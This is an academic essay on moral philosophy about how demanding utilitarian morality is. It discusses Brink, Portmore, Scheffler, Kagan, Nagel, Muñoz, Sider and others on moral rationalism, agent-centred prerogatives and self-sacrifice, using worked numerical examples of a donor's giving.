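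Other people who resist utilitarian demands do have a moral complaint. George refuses to work on chemical weapons because he thinks it would be wrong, and he would be baffled to hear that he was questioning the authority of morality. Most people who think that Joe may keep his kidney would say that he does nothing wrong by keeping it, not that he acts wrongly but has reason to do so.

Bruder and Tanyi's experiment with 100 euros suggests that ordinary people have both kinds of doubt. On average, the participants with the most cause to feel attached to the money thought they had reason to keep about 34 euros more than morality allowed, which fits Brink's diagnosis. But people also thought morality allowed them to keep about 26 euros, a judgment utilitarians still have to explain.

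### Conflict without full impartiality

Step 3 looks weaker because many moralities give rise to the same doubt. In Plato's *Republic*, Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible, so he can steal and kill without being caught. Plato used the story to ask why anyone should be just, and his idea of justice was nothing like a duty to maximise welfare. Brink observes in a note on the story that people are often in a similar position in real life, when they could ignore ordinary norms of cooperation and aid and be sure of getting away with it.

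A case in Portmore's *Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism* is even more awkward for Brink. Anita will die unless she gets a new heart. Her estranged uncle is a registered organ donor with the same rare blood and tissue type, and she could murder him without being caught. Common-sense morality forbids the murder, and Anita may well ask why she should die in order to obey it. Her question makes perfect sense, but it does not support utilitarianism. Portmore stipulates that the murder would slightly increase total welfare, so it is right by utilitarian standards, and the morality Anita doubts is the common-sense one.

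A conflict between morality and self-interest does not show that morality is fully impartial. Scheffler develops a view of this kind in his 1992 book *Human Morality*. He thinks morality is moderate. In favourable circumstances it lets people live more or less as they like within limits, but it can still require serious sacrifices. Someone who cares about her own life may then wonder whether to comply. How often this happens depends partly on how society is organised and on what people grow up caring about. Scheffler considers the suggestion that an overdemanding morality might have less authority than people suppose but, as Case points out, he does not finally endorse it.

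A moderate morality might require the donor to give only 6,000 dollars a year. She could doubt whether she had decisive reason to give even that much. Her doubt would assume that she had a duty to give 6,000 dollars, but it would not assume that she had a duty to give 59,400.

Brink could reply that people also have doubts about the larger sum, and that those doubts make sense only if morality requires it. But the doubts may be hypothetical. Someone can believe that she would have no good reason to obey a law requiring her to give away her house without believing that such a law exists. Similarly, the donor may think that if morality required her to give 59,400 dollars, she would lack decisive reason to comply. This gives her no reason to think that morality does require it, and many people would take it as a reason to think that it doesn't.

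The doubt would support Brink's conclusion better if most people were like Helen, who accepts the full demand before she asks whether to meet it. Even then, it would support impartial morality in general, and utilitarianism is only one impartial theory. An impartial theory could, for example, give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. In *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, Brink (1993) defended a version of utilitarianism that did this.

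### The argument in reverse

Moral rationalists accept Brink's claim that people often lack decisive reason to make the sacrifices utilitarianism requires, and they conclude from it that utilitarianism is false. Let $U$ stand for act utilitarianism, $M$ for "morality requires the donor to give away 59,400 dollars", and $D$ for "she has decisive reason to give away 59,400 dollars". These claims cannot all be true together with $U$:

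$$U \rightarrow M, \qquad M \rightarrow D, \qquad \neg D.$$

The first follows from the arithmetic of the donor's case, and the second from moral rationalism. Someone who accepts $\neg D$ has to give up either moral rationalism, as Brink is prepared to do, or $U$. A utilitarian who wants to keep moral rationalism has to deny $\neg D$ and hold that the donor does have decisive reason to give away nearly everything.

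Portmore sets out the rationalist's version as a general argument:

1. Some available act would maximise aggregate welfare, but the agent lacks decisive reason to do it.
2. If utilitarianism is true, morality requires her to do it.
3. Morality requires people to do only what they have decisive reason to do.
4. So morality does not require her to do it.
5. So utilitarianism is false.

The argument is valid, and a single example establishes its first premise. Portmore asks you to suppose that you can save either your partner or a stranger. Their lives contain equal welfare, except that the stranger's would contain one more second of mild pleasure. Utilitarianism requires you to save the stranger. But you and your partner have years of history together, and you care far more about your partner than about that extra second. Portmore cannot think of any plausible theory of reasons on which you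 would lack sufficient reason to save your partner.

Portmore's argument does not depend on the size of the sacrifice. He owns a small laptop that he uses only when travelling. In an imagined world where everyone is rich and happy, utilitarianism would require him to give it to somebody who already has four computers but would enjoy it very slightly more. He would hardly miss it, yet it is hard to believe that he has decisive reason to give it away. Anita's case does not depend on a large sacrifice either. Utilitarianism would require her to do something that benefits her, and she arguably lacks decisive reason to do it.

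Because these examples involve tiny gains, they are strong evidence against act utilitarianism but do little to settle how much the donor should give. When she is down to her last 1,200 dollars, each further dollar does only about twice as much good for others as for her, and she may well have sufficient reason to stop. It is less obvious that she has sufficient reason to buy a 5,000-dollar kitchen when the same money would save a life. A moral rationalist could hold that she does not, and could therefore accept a morality that required large donations.

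Paul Hurley's version rests on a weaker premise, quoted by Portmore, that rational agents "typically have decisive reasons" to avoid what a plausible moral theory counts as wrongdoing. On this premise, one strange case about a second of pleasure would not refute utilitarianism. But act utilitarianism condemns much of ordinary life, including most evenings spent watching television and nearly everything a well-off family buys for itself. If people usually have sufficient reason to do these things, act utilitarianism is implausible on Hurley's premise too.

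In *The challenge to consequentialism*, Hurley calls the underlying conflict "a troubling normative triad" and asks whether consequentialism demands too much or nothing at all. If Brink defends consequentialism by allowing that its requirements may not give anyone decisive reason to act, he risks making them resemble Case's unenforced law. Brink can answer that a requirement may give people strong reasons even if other reasons sometimes outweigh them. But he then needs to explain where those strong reasons come from, because externalism does not.

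### The argument from blame

The argument now depends on whether moral rationalism is true. Portmore claims to have made only a presumptive case for it, meaning that anyone who rejects it must also reject something intuitively plausible. A person who freely and knowingly fails to do what morality requires is open to blame. According to Portmore, however, she is open to blame only if she lacked sufficient reason for what she did. So whenever morality requires an act, she must lack sufficient reason to do anything else, which means she has decisive reason to do it. Stephen Darwall defends a similar link between blame and reasons, arguing that someone who can show that she had good and sufficient reasons has answered the charge against her.

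*The Division of Normativity* replies with the case of Brian, who has some savings. Morally, he should give most of them to people in great need, but as a friend he should buy something for a friend who is having a terrible day. Suppose that he has most reason overall to help his friend, and does so. Portmore would infer that Brian is not to blame and so did nothing wrong. But if there are different kinds of reasons, such as moral and prudential ones, there may also be different kinds of blame. Brian could then deserve moral blame even though he acted reasonably overall. To assume that he couldn't is to assume that moral rationalism is true.

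This reply shows that the argument from blame will not persuade a committed opponent, but it does little to make it attractive to say that a fully reasonable action can be blameworthy. It is odd to tell Brian both that he did what he had most reason to do and that he should feel guilty about it. Anita's case is a problem for moral rationalists, because most people would still blame her if her own survival turned out to give her sufficient reason to kill her uncle. A rationalist must say that it could never give her sufficient reason, and must then find a theory of reasons on which no one ever has sufficient reason to commit a serious wrong.

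Many utilitarians will be unmoved for another reason. Parfit and Singer have both argued, in different ways, that people can act wrongly without deserving blame. Someone who separates wrongness from blame in this way can deny that violating a moral requirement always makes a person blameworthy. But "wrong" then implies very little, since it no longer implies that the agent deserves blame or that she lacked sufficient reason for what she did.

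### Copp's complaint

In his book, Brink identifies the rightness of an act with its maximising welfare, which he conceives of objectively. He is also an externalist, and holds that the concept of morality does not guarantee that anyone has a reason to do what is right. Copp (1991) argues in *Moral realism* that this does not explain the normativity of moral judgment, meaning the way moral judgments are supposed to direct what people do and not only describe it.

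A nihilist, in Copp's sense, denies that there are any moral requirements. He can agree that the donor would produce the most welfare by giving away 59,400 dollars, but deny that anything requires her to do it. If Brink answers that being required just is maximising welfare, the nihilist will say that Brink has given a familiar fact a new name. Copp thinks Brink has no adequate reply.

Brink's best defence is probably that a requirement can be real without a built-in guarantee of reasons to comply. A tax law applies to a resident even if she does not care about it and would be better off not paying. Morality could apply to people in a similar way, while its importance came from the welfare at stake. Brink could then say that Helen violates a moral requirement. But this defence makes the third step less impressive, because a critic of utilitarianism who hears that morality demands nearly all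 her money will assume that the demand settles, or is at least meant to settle, what she should do. If it does neither, Brink has defended a less ambitious theory of morality than the one the critic was attacking.

### Nagel's five possibilities

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel lists five ways in which living morally might be related to living well. The first, which he associates with Aristotle, is that what counts as a moral life depends on what makes a life good for the person who lives it. The second, Plato's, is that a good life depends on morality, so nobody can live well without being just. If either is right, the novelist could not face a final choice between living morally and living well. The other three allow the two to conflict. Nietzsche thought that the good life should then take priority, utilitarians and Kantians have generally thought that morality should,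 and the last possibility is that neither always does.

Nagel rejects attempts to define the good life and the moral life in terms of each other. He hopes, with less confidence, that the reasons to act morally are always the stronger ones. He also thinks that an impersonal morality may have to limit its demands because the people who live by it have lives of their own. Nagel therefore protects morality's authority by adjusting its content, whereas Brink keeps the content fixed and lets the authority vary. Portmore's argument gives a reason to prefer Nagel's approach if moral rationalism is true. If moral rationalism is false, Brink can fairly ask why morality should require less just because people have good reasons to want it to.

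### From externalism to a form of egoism

In *A puzzle about the rational authority of morality*, Brink (1992) went on to examine whether the conflict could be removed altogether. The paper presents the problem as four claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true: (1) moral requirements apply to people whatever their aims or interests; (2) moral requirements give people reasons; (3) a person's reasons depend on her own aims or interests; and (4) helping others has no necessary connection to any aim or interest of the person who helps. If all four were true, someone morally required to give to the poor, who cared nothing about them and would gain nothing by helping, would both have a reason to give and lack one. Familiar theories avoid the contradiction by rejecting one of the claims.

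| Claim given up | Resulting view | The donor who cares nothing about the poor |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements apply whatever a person's aims or interests | Morality depends on the agent's aims or interests | Has no duty to give |
| Requirements give reasons | Externalism | Has a duty, but perhaps no reason to fulfil it |
| Reasons depend on the agent's aims or interests | Some reasons are impartial | Has a reason to give anyway |
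| Helping others has no necessary link to one's own good | Other people's good is part of one's own | Would benefit from giving, though she does not realise it |

Brink's 1986 argument relies on externalism, but in 1989 he mentioned that an objective theory of welfare could support an egoist justification of duties to others. He develops this idea in *Self-Love and Altruism*, where he calls it metaphysical egoism. A strategic egoist helps people because they will help him in return, so he has no reason to help when nobody is watching. A metaphysical egoist believes that other people's interests are partly her own, and this remains true even if the ring of Gyges makes her invisible.

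Brink starts from personal identity, which he thinks consists mostly in psychological continuity: a person's earlier beliefs, desires and intentions shape her later ones. This continuity is why she has reason to care about her future self. But people who share their lives also shape each other's beliefs and intentions, and Brink argues that the continuity between two people differs only in degree from the continuity within one life. A woman who helps her husband may therefore be promoting her own good, much as she does when she saves for her old age. Brink draws on Plato's discussions of love, Aristotle's account of friendship and the work of the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green.

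Metaphysical egoism gives much less support to helping strangers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stranger's welfare counts towards the donor's own interest at a fraction $w$ of its full value. Giving then benefits her until her income falls to $600/w$ dollars. She should stop at 6,000 dollars if $w$ is 0.1 and at 30,000 dollars if $w$ is 0.02, and she should give nothing if $w$ is below 0.01. Since she has no shared life with most of the people she could help, $w$ would presumably be very small.

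Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, had already made a similar point against attempts to base morality on self-interest. He argued that people benefit from caring about a fairly small number of others, but that being moral involves more than that. Brink does not claim to have solved this problem. He says that it is not always possible to accommodate both the parts of a person's good that concern only her and those that involve others. He thinks doing so would be a political achievement, and he is not confident that anyone can yet fully manage it.

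### Duties to friends and family

The largest change came in *Impartiality and Associative Duties* (Brink, 2001). Brink still thinks that consequentialists have fairly plausible replies to critics who want prerogatives and constraints. They can accommodate some of the intuitions behind these and dismiss others for lack of a good philosophical rationale. But he thinks that associative duties, which people owe to their friends, families and other associates, are harder to deal with. Unlike a prerogative, such a duty does not leave the choice to the agent, and unlike a prohibition on killing, which protects everybody, it is owed only to people with whom she has a special relationship.

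Brink argues that a consequentialist cannot account for these duties by treating friendship as valuable in itself, because she still could not say that a person has reason to put his own friend first when he could benefit a stranger's friend as much or more. The same problem arose earlier with parental care.

Brink also argues that associative duties have at least as good a rationale as any consequentialists can offer for their own theory. He notes that Kagan accepts that every moral theory, including utilitarianism, needs a rationale, but demands one only from utilitarianism's opponents.

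One attempt to supply the missing rationale is to imagine living all the affected lives one after another. If you had to live both Joe's life and Sally's, you would happily give up 20 units in one to gain 100 in the other. Brink objects that this supports utilitarianism only if you treat the two lives as stages of a single longer one. But Joe will never live Sally's life, and whether it is reasonable to treat their lives this way is the question in dispute.

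These claims conflict with part of the 1986 argument, where Brink said that the worry left over from the personal point of view was not a moral worry about utilitarianism. If people have associative duties that consequentialism cannot capture, some of that worry is moral after all. Affluent may think she owes her children things she does not owe strangers, and when she puts those things first she is appealing to morality, not questioning its authority. Music lessons may be too much of a luxury to count among them, but feeding her children or looking after them when they are ill surely would, even if the same time and money could do more good elsewhere.

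Brink still seems to be working on these questions. In his CV, Brink (2024) lists a book under contract, *Self & Others*, about prudence, morality and how they relate. He also plans a paper about Mrs Jellyby, the character in Dickens's *Bleak House* who neglects her own children while she organises a charitable project in Africa.

Brink's original diagnosis may still apply to people whose projects are purely their own. The novelist has no duty to herself to finish her book comparable to a mother's duty to feed her child, and she could give the book up without wronging anyone. So if she refuses to abandon it for the ten people, she cannot appeal to associative duties. She must either doubt, as Brink suggested in 1986, that morality always gives her decisive reason to comply, or find a moral permission to put her own work first.

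## Permissions to give one's own interests extra weight

To finish her book without doing wrong, the novelist needs a moral permission to put it ahead of the ten people, and that permission must also leave her free to give the book up. Nagel and Scheffler both tried to provide such a permission by adding an agent-relative element to the duty to promote the good. Kagan found neither attempt adequate, and much of the later literature is an attempt to solve the problems he raised.

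### Nagel's reasons of autonomy

In "The Limits of Objectivity", lectures published in 1980, Nagel argues that people have what he calls reasons of autonomy. These are agent-relative reasons that come from a person's own desires, projects, commitments and ties, and they limit what she must do for the sake of agent-neutral values. If Nagel has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise that may be just as strong as his reason to want the headache gone, but other people have little or no reason to care whether he practises. Nagel admits that this distinction is easier to believe in than to explain.

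Nagel explains this by saying that people adopt their ambitions, whereas nobody chooses to dislike pain. An outsider can understand the pianist's ambition and see that it gives him reasons to practise, but cannot accept those reasons as her own unless she comes to share the ambition. Kagan objects that this only repeats the claim, because the fact that she does not share his desire does not show why it gives her no reason to help. Nagel says one would have to be deranged to think that an ambition like this mattered impersonally. Kagan replies that it might matter impersonally *because* the pianist wants it, even if it would have no value otherwise.

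Kagan suggests a better explanation on Nagel's behalf, which is that people may be responsible for the desires they choose, so others need not help satisfy them. Some similarly think that the lazy deserve no help with troubles they brought on themselves. But this explanation would not fit every project, since Affluent did not choose to love her children in the way that someone chooses to take up the piano.

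Nagel did not need to deny that ambitions matter impersonally. A permission requires only that the pianist's ambition give him some reason that other people lack, even if it gives them reasons too. If Nagel's denial were correct, it would reduce the demands of morality in a different way, because the novelist would have a reason to relieve the ten people's hunger but no direct reason to help them carry out their projects. Kagan points out that this would be a discovery about which things are good, and that the duty to produce as much good as possible would remain.

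### Scheffler's prerogative

Scheffler's prerogative allows each agent to give her own interests a certain amount of extra weight. Kagan finds Scheffler's statement of the rule garbled and restates it. Suppose an agent would rather do $S$ than some better act $O$. Let $G$ be how much she gains by doing $S$ instead of $O$, and let $L$ be how much everyone else loses. She may do $S$ if, for every such alternative,

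$$L \leq M \times G,$$

where $M$ is the largest weight she may give to her own interests. If $M$ is 1, the rule is ordinary consequentialism, and if $M$ is infinite, she may always do what is best for herself. She may also use a smaller weight than $M$, including 1, so the rule always permits the act with the best consequences.

An $M$ of 10 is just large enough to permit the novelist to finish her book. In the version of her case where being able to carry out a project is worth 2,000 units, funding the ten people produces 20,050 units and finishing the book produces 2,100. The loss to others is a little under ten times her gain, however she and her readers share the pleasure of the book, so she may do either. If her money could help eleven people, she would have to fund them.

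When the donor with 60,000 dollars has $y$ dollars of income left, giving another dollar costs her $1/y$ of a unit and gains the recipients 1/600. She may stop giving when their gain is no more than $M$ times her loss, which is when her income has fallen to $600M$ dollars.

| $M$ | She may keep | She must give | Lives saved a year, at 5,000 dollars each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 59,400 | 11.9 |
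| 10 | 6,000 | 54,000 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 6 |
| 90 | 54,000 | 6,000 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |

The permission has to hold against every better alternative, which reduces how much the donor may keep. If she could only keep everything or give 59,400, keeping everything would gain her 4.61 units and others would lose 99, so an $M$ of 22 would let her keep it all. Because she can also give any amount in between, the same $M$ lets her keep only 13,200.

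The rule also depends on whose interests get the extra weight. The music lessons are worth 2 units to Affluent and 8 to her children, while the donation is worth 200 to strangers. If she may give extra weight only to her own interests, she gains 2 and others lose 192, so $M$ would have to be at least 96. If the weight also covers her children, 20 is enough. A parent's special duties can also reduce the permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands, by Thomas Hurka, gives the example of someone who may prefer one unit for herself to ten for a stranger. If her duty to her child is five times as strong as her duty to a stranger, she may prefer one unit for herself to only two for the child.

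It is hard to find one value of $M$ that gives believable answers in every case. Limiting the donor's duty to a tenth of her income requires an $M$ of 90, but then she may avoid a headache even if this gives a stranger ninety equally bad ones. Several philosophers therefore let the weight grow with the size of the sacrifice. In Hurka's illustration, you might have to accept a headache if it spares others five times as much harm, but you would have to lose your legs or your life only if the benefit to others were twenty or thirty times as great as your loss. For some sacrifices the weight may have no upper limit, so that nobody has to accept being tortured to death, however many lives it would save.

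### Reasons that permit without requiring

Kagan argues that Nagel cannot explain why people are permitted to make sacrifices. On Nagel's account, the novelist may finish her book when her agent-relative reasons to do so outweigh the agent-neutral reasons to fund the ten. But if she then gives up the book to fund the ten, she acts against the stronger reasons, which makes a sacrifice that most people would admire irrational.

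Heyd, whose book on supererogation Kagan also reviews, avoids this result by holding that the two kinds of reason cannot be compared in strength. Since neither outweighs the other, the novelist may act on either. Kagan replies that Heyd then cannot explain why anyone is ever *required* to help. If you could save a life by pressing a button, you would surely have to, even if you wanted to spend those two seconds on something else. Heyd would have to say that your own reasons are so weak in this case that the others outweigh them. Kagan does not see how reasons that cannot be compared could become comparable just because some of them are weak.

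Parfit's later view lies between these two. He thinks the reasons can be compared, but only roughly, so there is a range of cases in which neither kind is stronger. If the range runs from five to twenty, the novelist may choose freely whenever others would gain between five and twenty times what she loses. She must help if they would gain more than that. This allows for both requirements and options, but Kagan's problem returns when others would gain less than five times what she loses. Someone who can have nine units for herself or give ten to another person has more reason to take the nine, so being generous would be a mistake. Hurka also doubts that people's freedom to choose depends on reasons having no precise strengths. It would be odd if the novelist lost her option as soon as somebody worked out exactly how strong her reasons were.

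A more promising reply starts from Joshua Gert's distinction between two roles a reason can play. A requiring reason counts towards making an act obligatory. A justifying reason can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, but does nothing to make it obligatory. Similarly, a parking permit allows its holder to park in a certain street but gives her no reason to go there. Hurka and Esther Shubert speak of permissions that have weights, and Daniel Muñoz uses the word "prerogatives". Theron Pummer distinguishes requiring from permitting reasons, according to a review of his book *The Rules of Rescue* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

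Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, applies the idea to a case of Joe Horton's. You come across a collapsing building with two people inside. You can walk on, or you can hold up the rubble, which will crush your arms. If you hold it up, you can let out one person or both, and your arms will suffer the same damage either way. Muñoz proposes that an option is wrong if the reasons for some alternative are stronger than the option's own reasons and prerogatives put together. He assigns these weights:

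| | Do nothing | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Doing nothing has a combined weight of 11, and the reasons for saving both weigh only 10, so you may walk on. Saving both is also permissible. Only the top row counts towards what you have most reason to do, so the heroic act is the best-supported one and isn't irrational. But you would have to save the people inside if there were enough of them for the reasons to save them to reach 12. The account therefore avoids both of Kagan's problems.

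Surprisingly, it follows that saving only one person is wrong, even though it is better than walking on, which is permissible. Muñoz accepts this. Your prerogative lets you keep your arms, but once you have decided to give them up, it cannot excuse leaving someone behind. Kagan's formula has the same result, since $G$ is zero when the agent loses the same amount under both options. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong for a donor to give 5,000 dollars to a programme that did a tenth as much good as another available to her, if she had nothing to gain from her choice.

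Muñoz also argues that prerogatives depend on which options a person is comparing. In a case adapted from Frances Kamm, you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. You may break the promise to save a life at the cost of your arms, and you may refuse to give up your arms. But you may not stay at home and skip the lunch. If doing nothing always carried a prerogative of 10, that would easily outweigh an ordinary promise. Muñoz answers that doing nothing has this prerogative only when compared with options that would crush your arms, and having lunch would not.

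This work shows that a permission of the kind Nagel and Scheffler wanted is coherent. But the weights in the table are stipulated, and a utilitarian can ask why the second row should contain anything.

### The uncle's inheritance

Kagan's formula doesn't distinguish between causing a loss and allowing it, so if a person may let others lose up to $M$ times what she gains, she may also inflict that loss on them. Kagan's example is killing a rich uncle to inherit 10,000 dollars. He argues that any $M$ small enough to forbid the murder would also require people to give 10,000 dollars to save a stranger's life, which most people believe nobody has to do. On the logarithmic scale the two cases differ slightly, because gaining 10,000 dollars benefits a person less than losing 10,000 would harm her, but an inheritance of 12,000 would make up the difference.

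With an $M$ of 10, Scheffler's theory would even allow a person to kill ten others to save her own life. Act utilitarianism forbids this, so on this point it is closer to common sense than Scheffler's theory, which he meant as an improvement on it.

The obvious repair is to add a constraint against harming people. Scheffler had rejected constraints, and he later discussed why it seems paradoxical for morality to forbid the best available outcome (Scheffler 1985). Hurka thinks that anyone who accepts prerogatives must also accept constraints.

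Hurka describes a view on which losses to the agent can also count against a constraint, though the constraint usually outweighs them. Suppose it is wrong to kill an innocent person unless this will save at least 100 others, and that your permission to save your own life is as strong as the duty to save ten lives. You could never kill an innocent person just to save yourself, but you could kill one to save yourself and 90 others.

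Many philosophers find even this too permissive, because they think that what the agent stands to lose carries no weight against a duty not to kill. In a passage Muñoz quotes, Hurka and Shubert argue that if it is wrong to kill one person to save two, it is equally wrong when one of the two is you. Others allow exceptions. If someone has thrown an innocent heavy man off a cliff and he is about to land on you, many people think you may destroy him with a ray gun. Yet most of them deny that you may stop a runaway trolley by throwing a bystander in front of it.

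Kagan asked in 1984 why avoiding a sacrifice should permit an agent to let a stranger die but not to kill one. In Dale Dorsey's example, you can leave Roy alone, or you can beat him up, take his money, and spend it either on a new car for yourself or on saving ten lives. Dorsey thinks that you need not give up a car to save the ten, and Muñoz grants the point for the sake of argument. But wanting the car does not permit you to rob Roy, even though you would gain the same car.

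Muñoz suggests that the difference could lie in rights, since a right to spend your own money on yourself does not include a right to take Roy's. This seems the most satisfying answer to Kagan, because it explains the limit by the source of the permission, without adding a separate rule to block the bad cases. If the donor may keep some of her income because it is hers, that reason gives her no claim to her uncle's life. But only someone who bases the permission on what belongs to the agent can give this answer. Scheffler bases it on how much people care about their own projects, which does not by itself rule out killing an uncle for an inheritance one cares about very much.

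### From caring to being permitted

Scheffler's own justification starts from the fact that people care about their projects out of proportion to the projects' impartial weight. He argues that an adequate morality must take this fact into account, and that there are at least two rational ways to do so. Under what he calls the maximisation strategy, a consequentialist counts the hardship of abandoning a project when adding up the consequences. The liberation strategy gives people a prerogative to put extra weight on their own projects. Scheffler thinks the liberation strategy takes account of the personal point of view at least as well, so he concludes that there is a principled case for prerogatives, though he does not claim that every acceptable morality must have one.

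Kagan agrees that if giving up a life's work is especially painful, any sensible theory of welfare will count that pain. But he finds no reason in Scheffler's argument to let people give their own interests extra weight beyond that. People do care more about their own projects and often act accordingly. Concluding that they may do so would be, in Kagan's words, "a quick road to egoism", because the same reasoning would permit anything people were strongly inclined to do. A limited prerogative doesn't fully reflect how people feel, either. The pianist may care a thousand times more about his own career than about a stranger's, and if morality lets him give it only ten times as much weight, he must still act against his own preference most of the time.

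Kagan mentions two ways to fill the gap, without being sure that either would work. One is that moral requirements must be able to motivate people, and a duty always to promote the good could not. The other is that commitments and close relationships are valuable, and people can have them only if morality leaves some room for the personal point of view. Juan, Railton's sophisticated consequentialist, is a problem for the second suggestion, since he seems to love his wife without believing he may visit her whenever he likes.

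Fiona Woollard bases the permission on ownership. She argues that if people had to give up their bodies, time and resources whenever someone else would benefit slightly more, these things would be no more theirs than anyone else's. This fits Joe's case well, because hardly anyone doubts that his kidneys belong to him. It is less persuasive about money, because the donor's claim to her salary depends partly on laws and institutions, and a recipient might ask why those rules should settle what she owes him. Kagan's reply to Heyd also applies here, since Joe might have a duty to offer his kidney even if no one may take it from him. Woollard therefore needs ownership to include a moral permission to refuse, and a utilitarian will say that this is the point in dispute.

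Michael Slote and Seana Shiffrin appeal to autonomy. They think it is good for people to have a wide range of morally permissible options, whereas act utilitarianism leaves a person only one unless several tie for best. This supports permitting some choices that Kagan's formula forbids. Suppose two careers would suit you equally well, but one would do slightly more good. You gain nothing by choosing the other, so the formula forbids it, yet most people think you may decide the main course of your own life. Defenders of autonomy can say that being denied this choice is itself a loss to you. But aid would also give its recipients more choices, so Slote and Shiffrin need to explain why the donor's freedom from moral requirements is worth more than the practical freedom she could give to others.

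Kamm and Seth Lazar argue that the permission reflects people's moral status. If a person always had to do whatever most promotes the good, they say, she would matter only as a means to that good and not as an end in herself. A utilitarian can answer that the donor's welfare counts in the total as much as anyone else's, so she is never merely a means. This is a fair reply, but it may miss Kamm and Lazar's worry. Counting the donor's welfare gives her no authority over what happens to her, because what she must do still depends only on the total.

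Kagan later asked whether such arguments support permissions or only describe them in grander language. The argument from ownership seems to do best on this test, since people already believe in ownership for other reasons and it explains why the permission does not cover harming others. But it doesn't show how large the permission is. If Joe had to give up his kidney only when others would gain more than twice what he lost, the kidney would still be more his than theirs.

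Garrett Cullity argues that a morality without permissions undermines itself. If it is wrong for a donor to spend $1,000 on pleasures for herself, it must also be wrong for the recipients to spend it on pleasures for themselves. But she can hardly have a duty to help other people do what would be wrong for her. Richard Arneson replies that Cullity confuses what is right with what is good. The recipients may be wrong to spend the money on themselves, but they will still benefit from it, and because they are poorer, they will benefit more than she would have. Arneson's reply seems correct. Besides, most of the donor's money would go on food and medicine, which even a strict utilitarian would allow the recipients to buy.

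### Putting oneself last

People usually think that a person may favour herself, and also that she may give up a larger benefit so that somebody else can have a smaller one. A prerogative to favour oneself covers only the first permission. Cholbi (2020), in *Must I Benefit Myself?*, describes Josephine, a philosophy student who is about to take the last place on a course taught by her favourite professor. She instead tells her friend Kelly about the place, although she knows that Kelly will get less out of it, and ends up in a dull course. If the place is worth 10 units to Josephine and 6 to Kelly, act utilitarianism implies that Josephine's generosity is wrong.

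Scheffler's prerogative does not help Josephine, because it never lets her count her own interests for less than their full weight. For the same reason, it forbids the novelist to give up her book for the million quiz viewers. One solution is to let people discount their interests as well as magnify them. Josephine would need to count her own welfare at no more than 0.6 of its value, and the novelist hers at a little under half. Hurka thinks a theory of weighted permissions could include this, but only if it gave up Scheffler's justification, because people's tendency to care more about their own projects can hardly explain why they are permitted to care less about them.

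Cholbi's other example is Igor, a frail old man with no family, who contentedly spends his time on military history and televised sport. When his building catches fire, he ignores the order to leave and dies. His death benefits nobody and harms no one else. Many people would call his choice foolish but not immoral, whereas act utilitarianism condemns it for the same reason it would condemn letting a neighbour die.

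Sider (1993), in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, proposes Self/Other Utilitarianism for such cases. An act is wrong only if some alternative is better both in total and for everyone other than the agent. Josephine may keep the place, but she may also help Kelly, because keeping it would be better in total but worse for Kelly. Sider rejects the simpler idea that agents should ignore their own welfare, because it would require him to suffer great pain to spare someone else a minor inconvenience, a sacrifice he thinks is permitted but not required.

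Cholbi objects that Sider's theory still condemns Igor, but this seems to be a mistake about how the theory handles ties. For Sider, an act is wrong only if some alternative is better both in total and for people other than the agent. Leaving the building would be better for Igor, and so better in total, but no better for anyone else. Cholbi's other objection is harder to answer. Sider admits that his ranking does not correspond to any independently important facts about value, so it may simply restate the judgments it was designed to fit.

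Sider's theory permits the donor to sacrifice more than act utilitarianism requires, but not less, so it does not reduce her burden. Until she is down to 600 dollars, each further gift increases both total welfare and the welfare of others, so she must make it. Below 600 dollars, she may keep giving or stop.

Weighted permissions allow people to neglect their own good, but they do not explain why it is foolish to do so. A permission gives Igor no reason to save himself. Hurka notes that, on such a theory, his only reason would come from the general duty to promote everyone's good, which would make his choice a moral failing rather than an imprudent act. Many people think Igor also has an ordinary self-interested reason to leave the building, and a theory that contains only moral duties and permissions does not include that reason.

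On his website, Muñoz traces prerogatives to duties that people owe to themselves and can waive. This would explain why a person may either make a sacrifice or refuse it. If Joe owes it to himself not to give up a kidney, he can insist on that duty or release himself from it, as a creditor can collect a debt or forgive it. The account also suggests an answer to a question from John Taurek that Muñoz quotes at the front of his dissertation, *What We Owe to Ourselves*. Taurek thinks that B may keep his arm even if losing it would save C's life, and he asks why a third person choosing between B's arm and C's life should not be permitted to make the same choice. If B's permission comes from a duty he owes to himself, it does not extend to the third person, who would need some other justification for saving the arm.

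There is presumably some limit to how far people may neglect themselves. Cholbi mentions a theme in feminist writing, that patriarchal cultures encourage women to put other people's interests before their own, which damages their self-respect. A woman who always puts others first may be doing nothing wrong, but anyone who praises her for it should ask how freely she formed that preference.

### Demands that repeat

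Even a generous $M$ limits only how much a person must give up relative to what others gain, so it does not cap her total sacrifice. At an $M$ of 10, the donor must give 54,000 dollars this year, and the same again next year if her earnings don't change. Over forty years at those earnings, she would give away 2.16 million dollars and lose 92 units of welfare, while others would gain 3,600.

Suppose you may give your own interests 10 times the weight of other people's. You pass a drowning child every hour, and with each rescue you lose 1 unit and the child gains 1,000. Because 1,000 is more than 10 times 1, you must stop every time, and you never get to do anything else. Considering the rescues together doesn't change this, since after 300 of them you have lost 300 units and others have gained 300,000, which is the same ratio. If the gain from each sacrifice in a series is more than 10 times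 your loss, the same is true of the whole series.

Defenders of a fixed ratio could accept this demand, which is weaker than the one act utilitarians must accept. But many people think that nobody could have a duty to spend a whole life rescuing children from ponds. One repair is to cap lifetime sacrifice. If the cap were 500 units, you could stop after saving 500 children at one unit each. But you could then refuse to save the next child even if it cost you only a dollar, which seems plainly wrong.

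Pummer suggests a more flexible repair, in which the permission grows stronger as a person's lifetime sacrifice increases. Suppose $M$ starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every 10 units she has given up. If a charity can always turn 1 unit of her welfare into 60 for others, she must contribute until she has lost 500 units, when $M$ reaches 60. She may then stop giving to the charity, but she must still save a drowning child if doing so means losing 1 unit, because the child would gain 1,000. Pummer counts her future sacrifices as well as her past ones.

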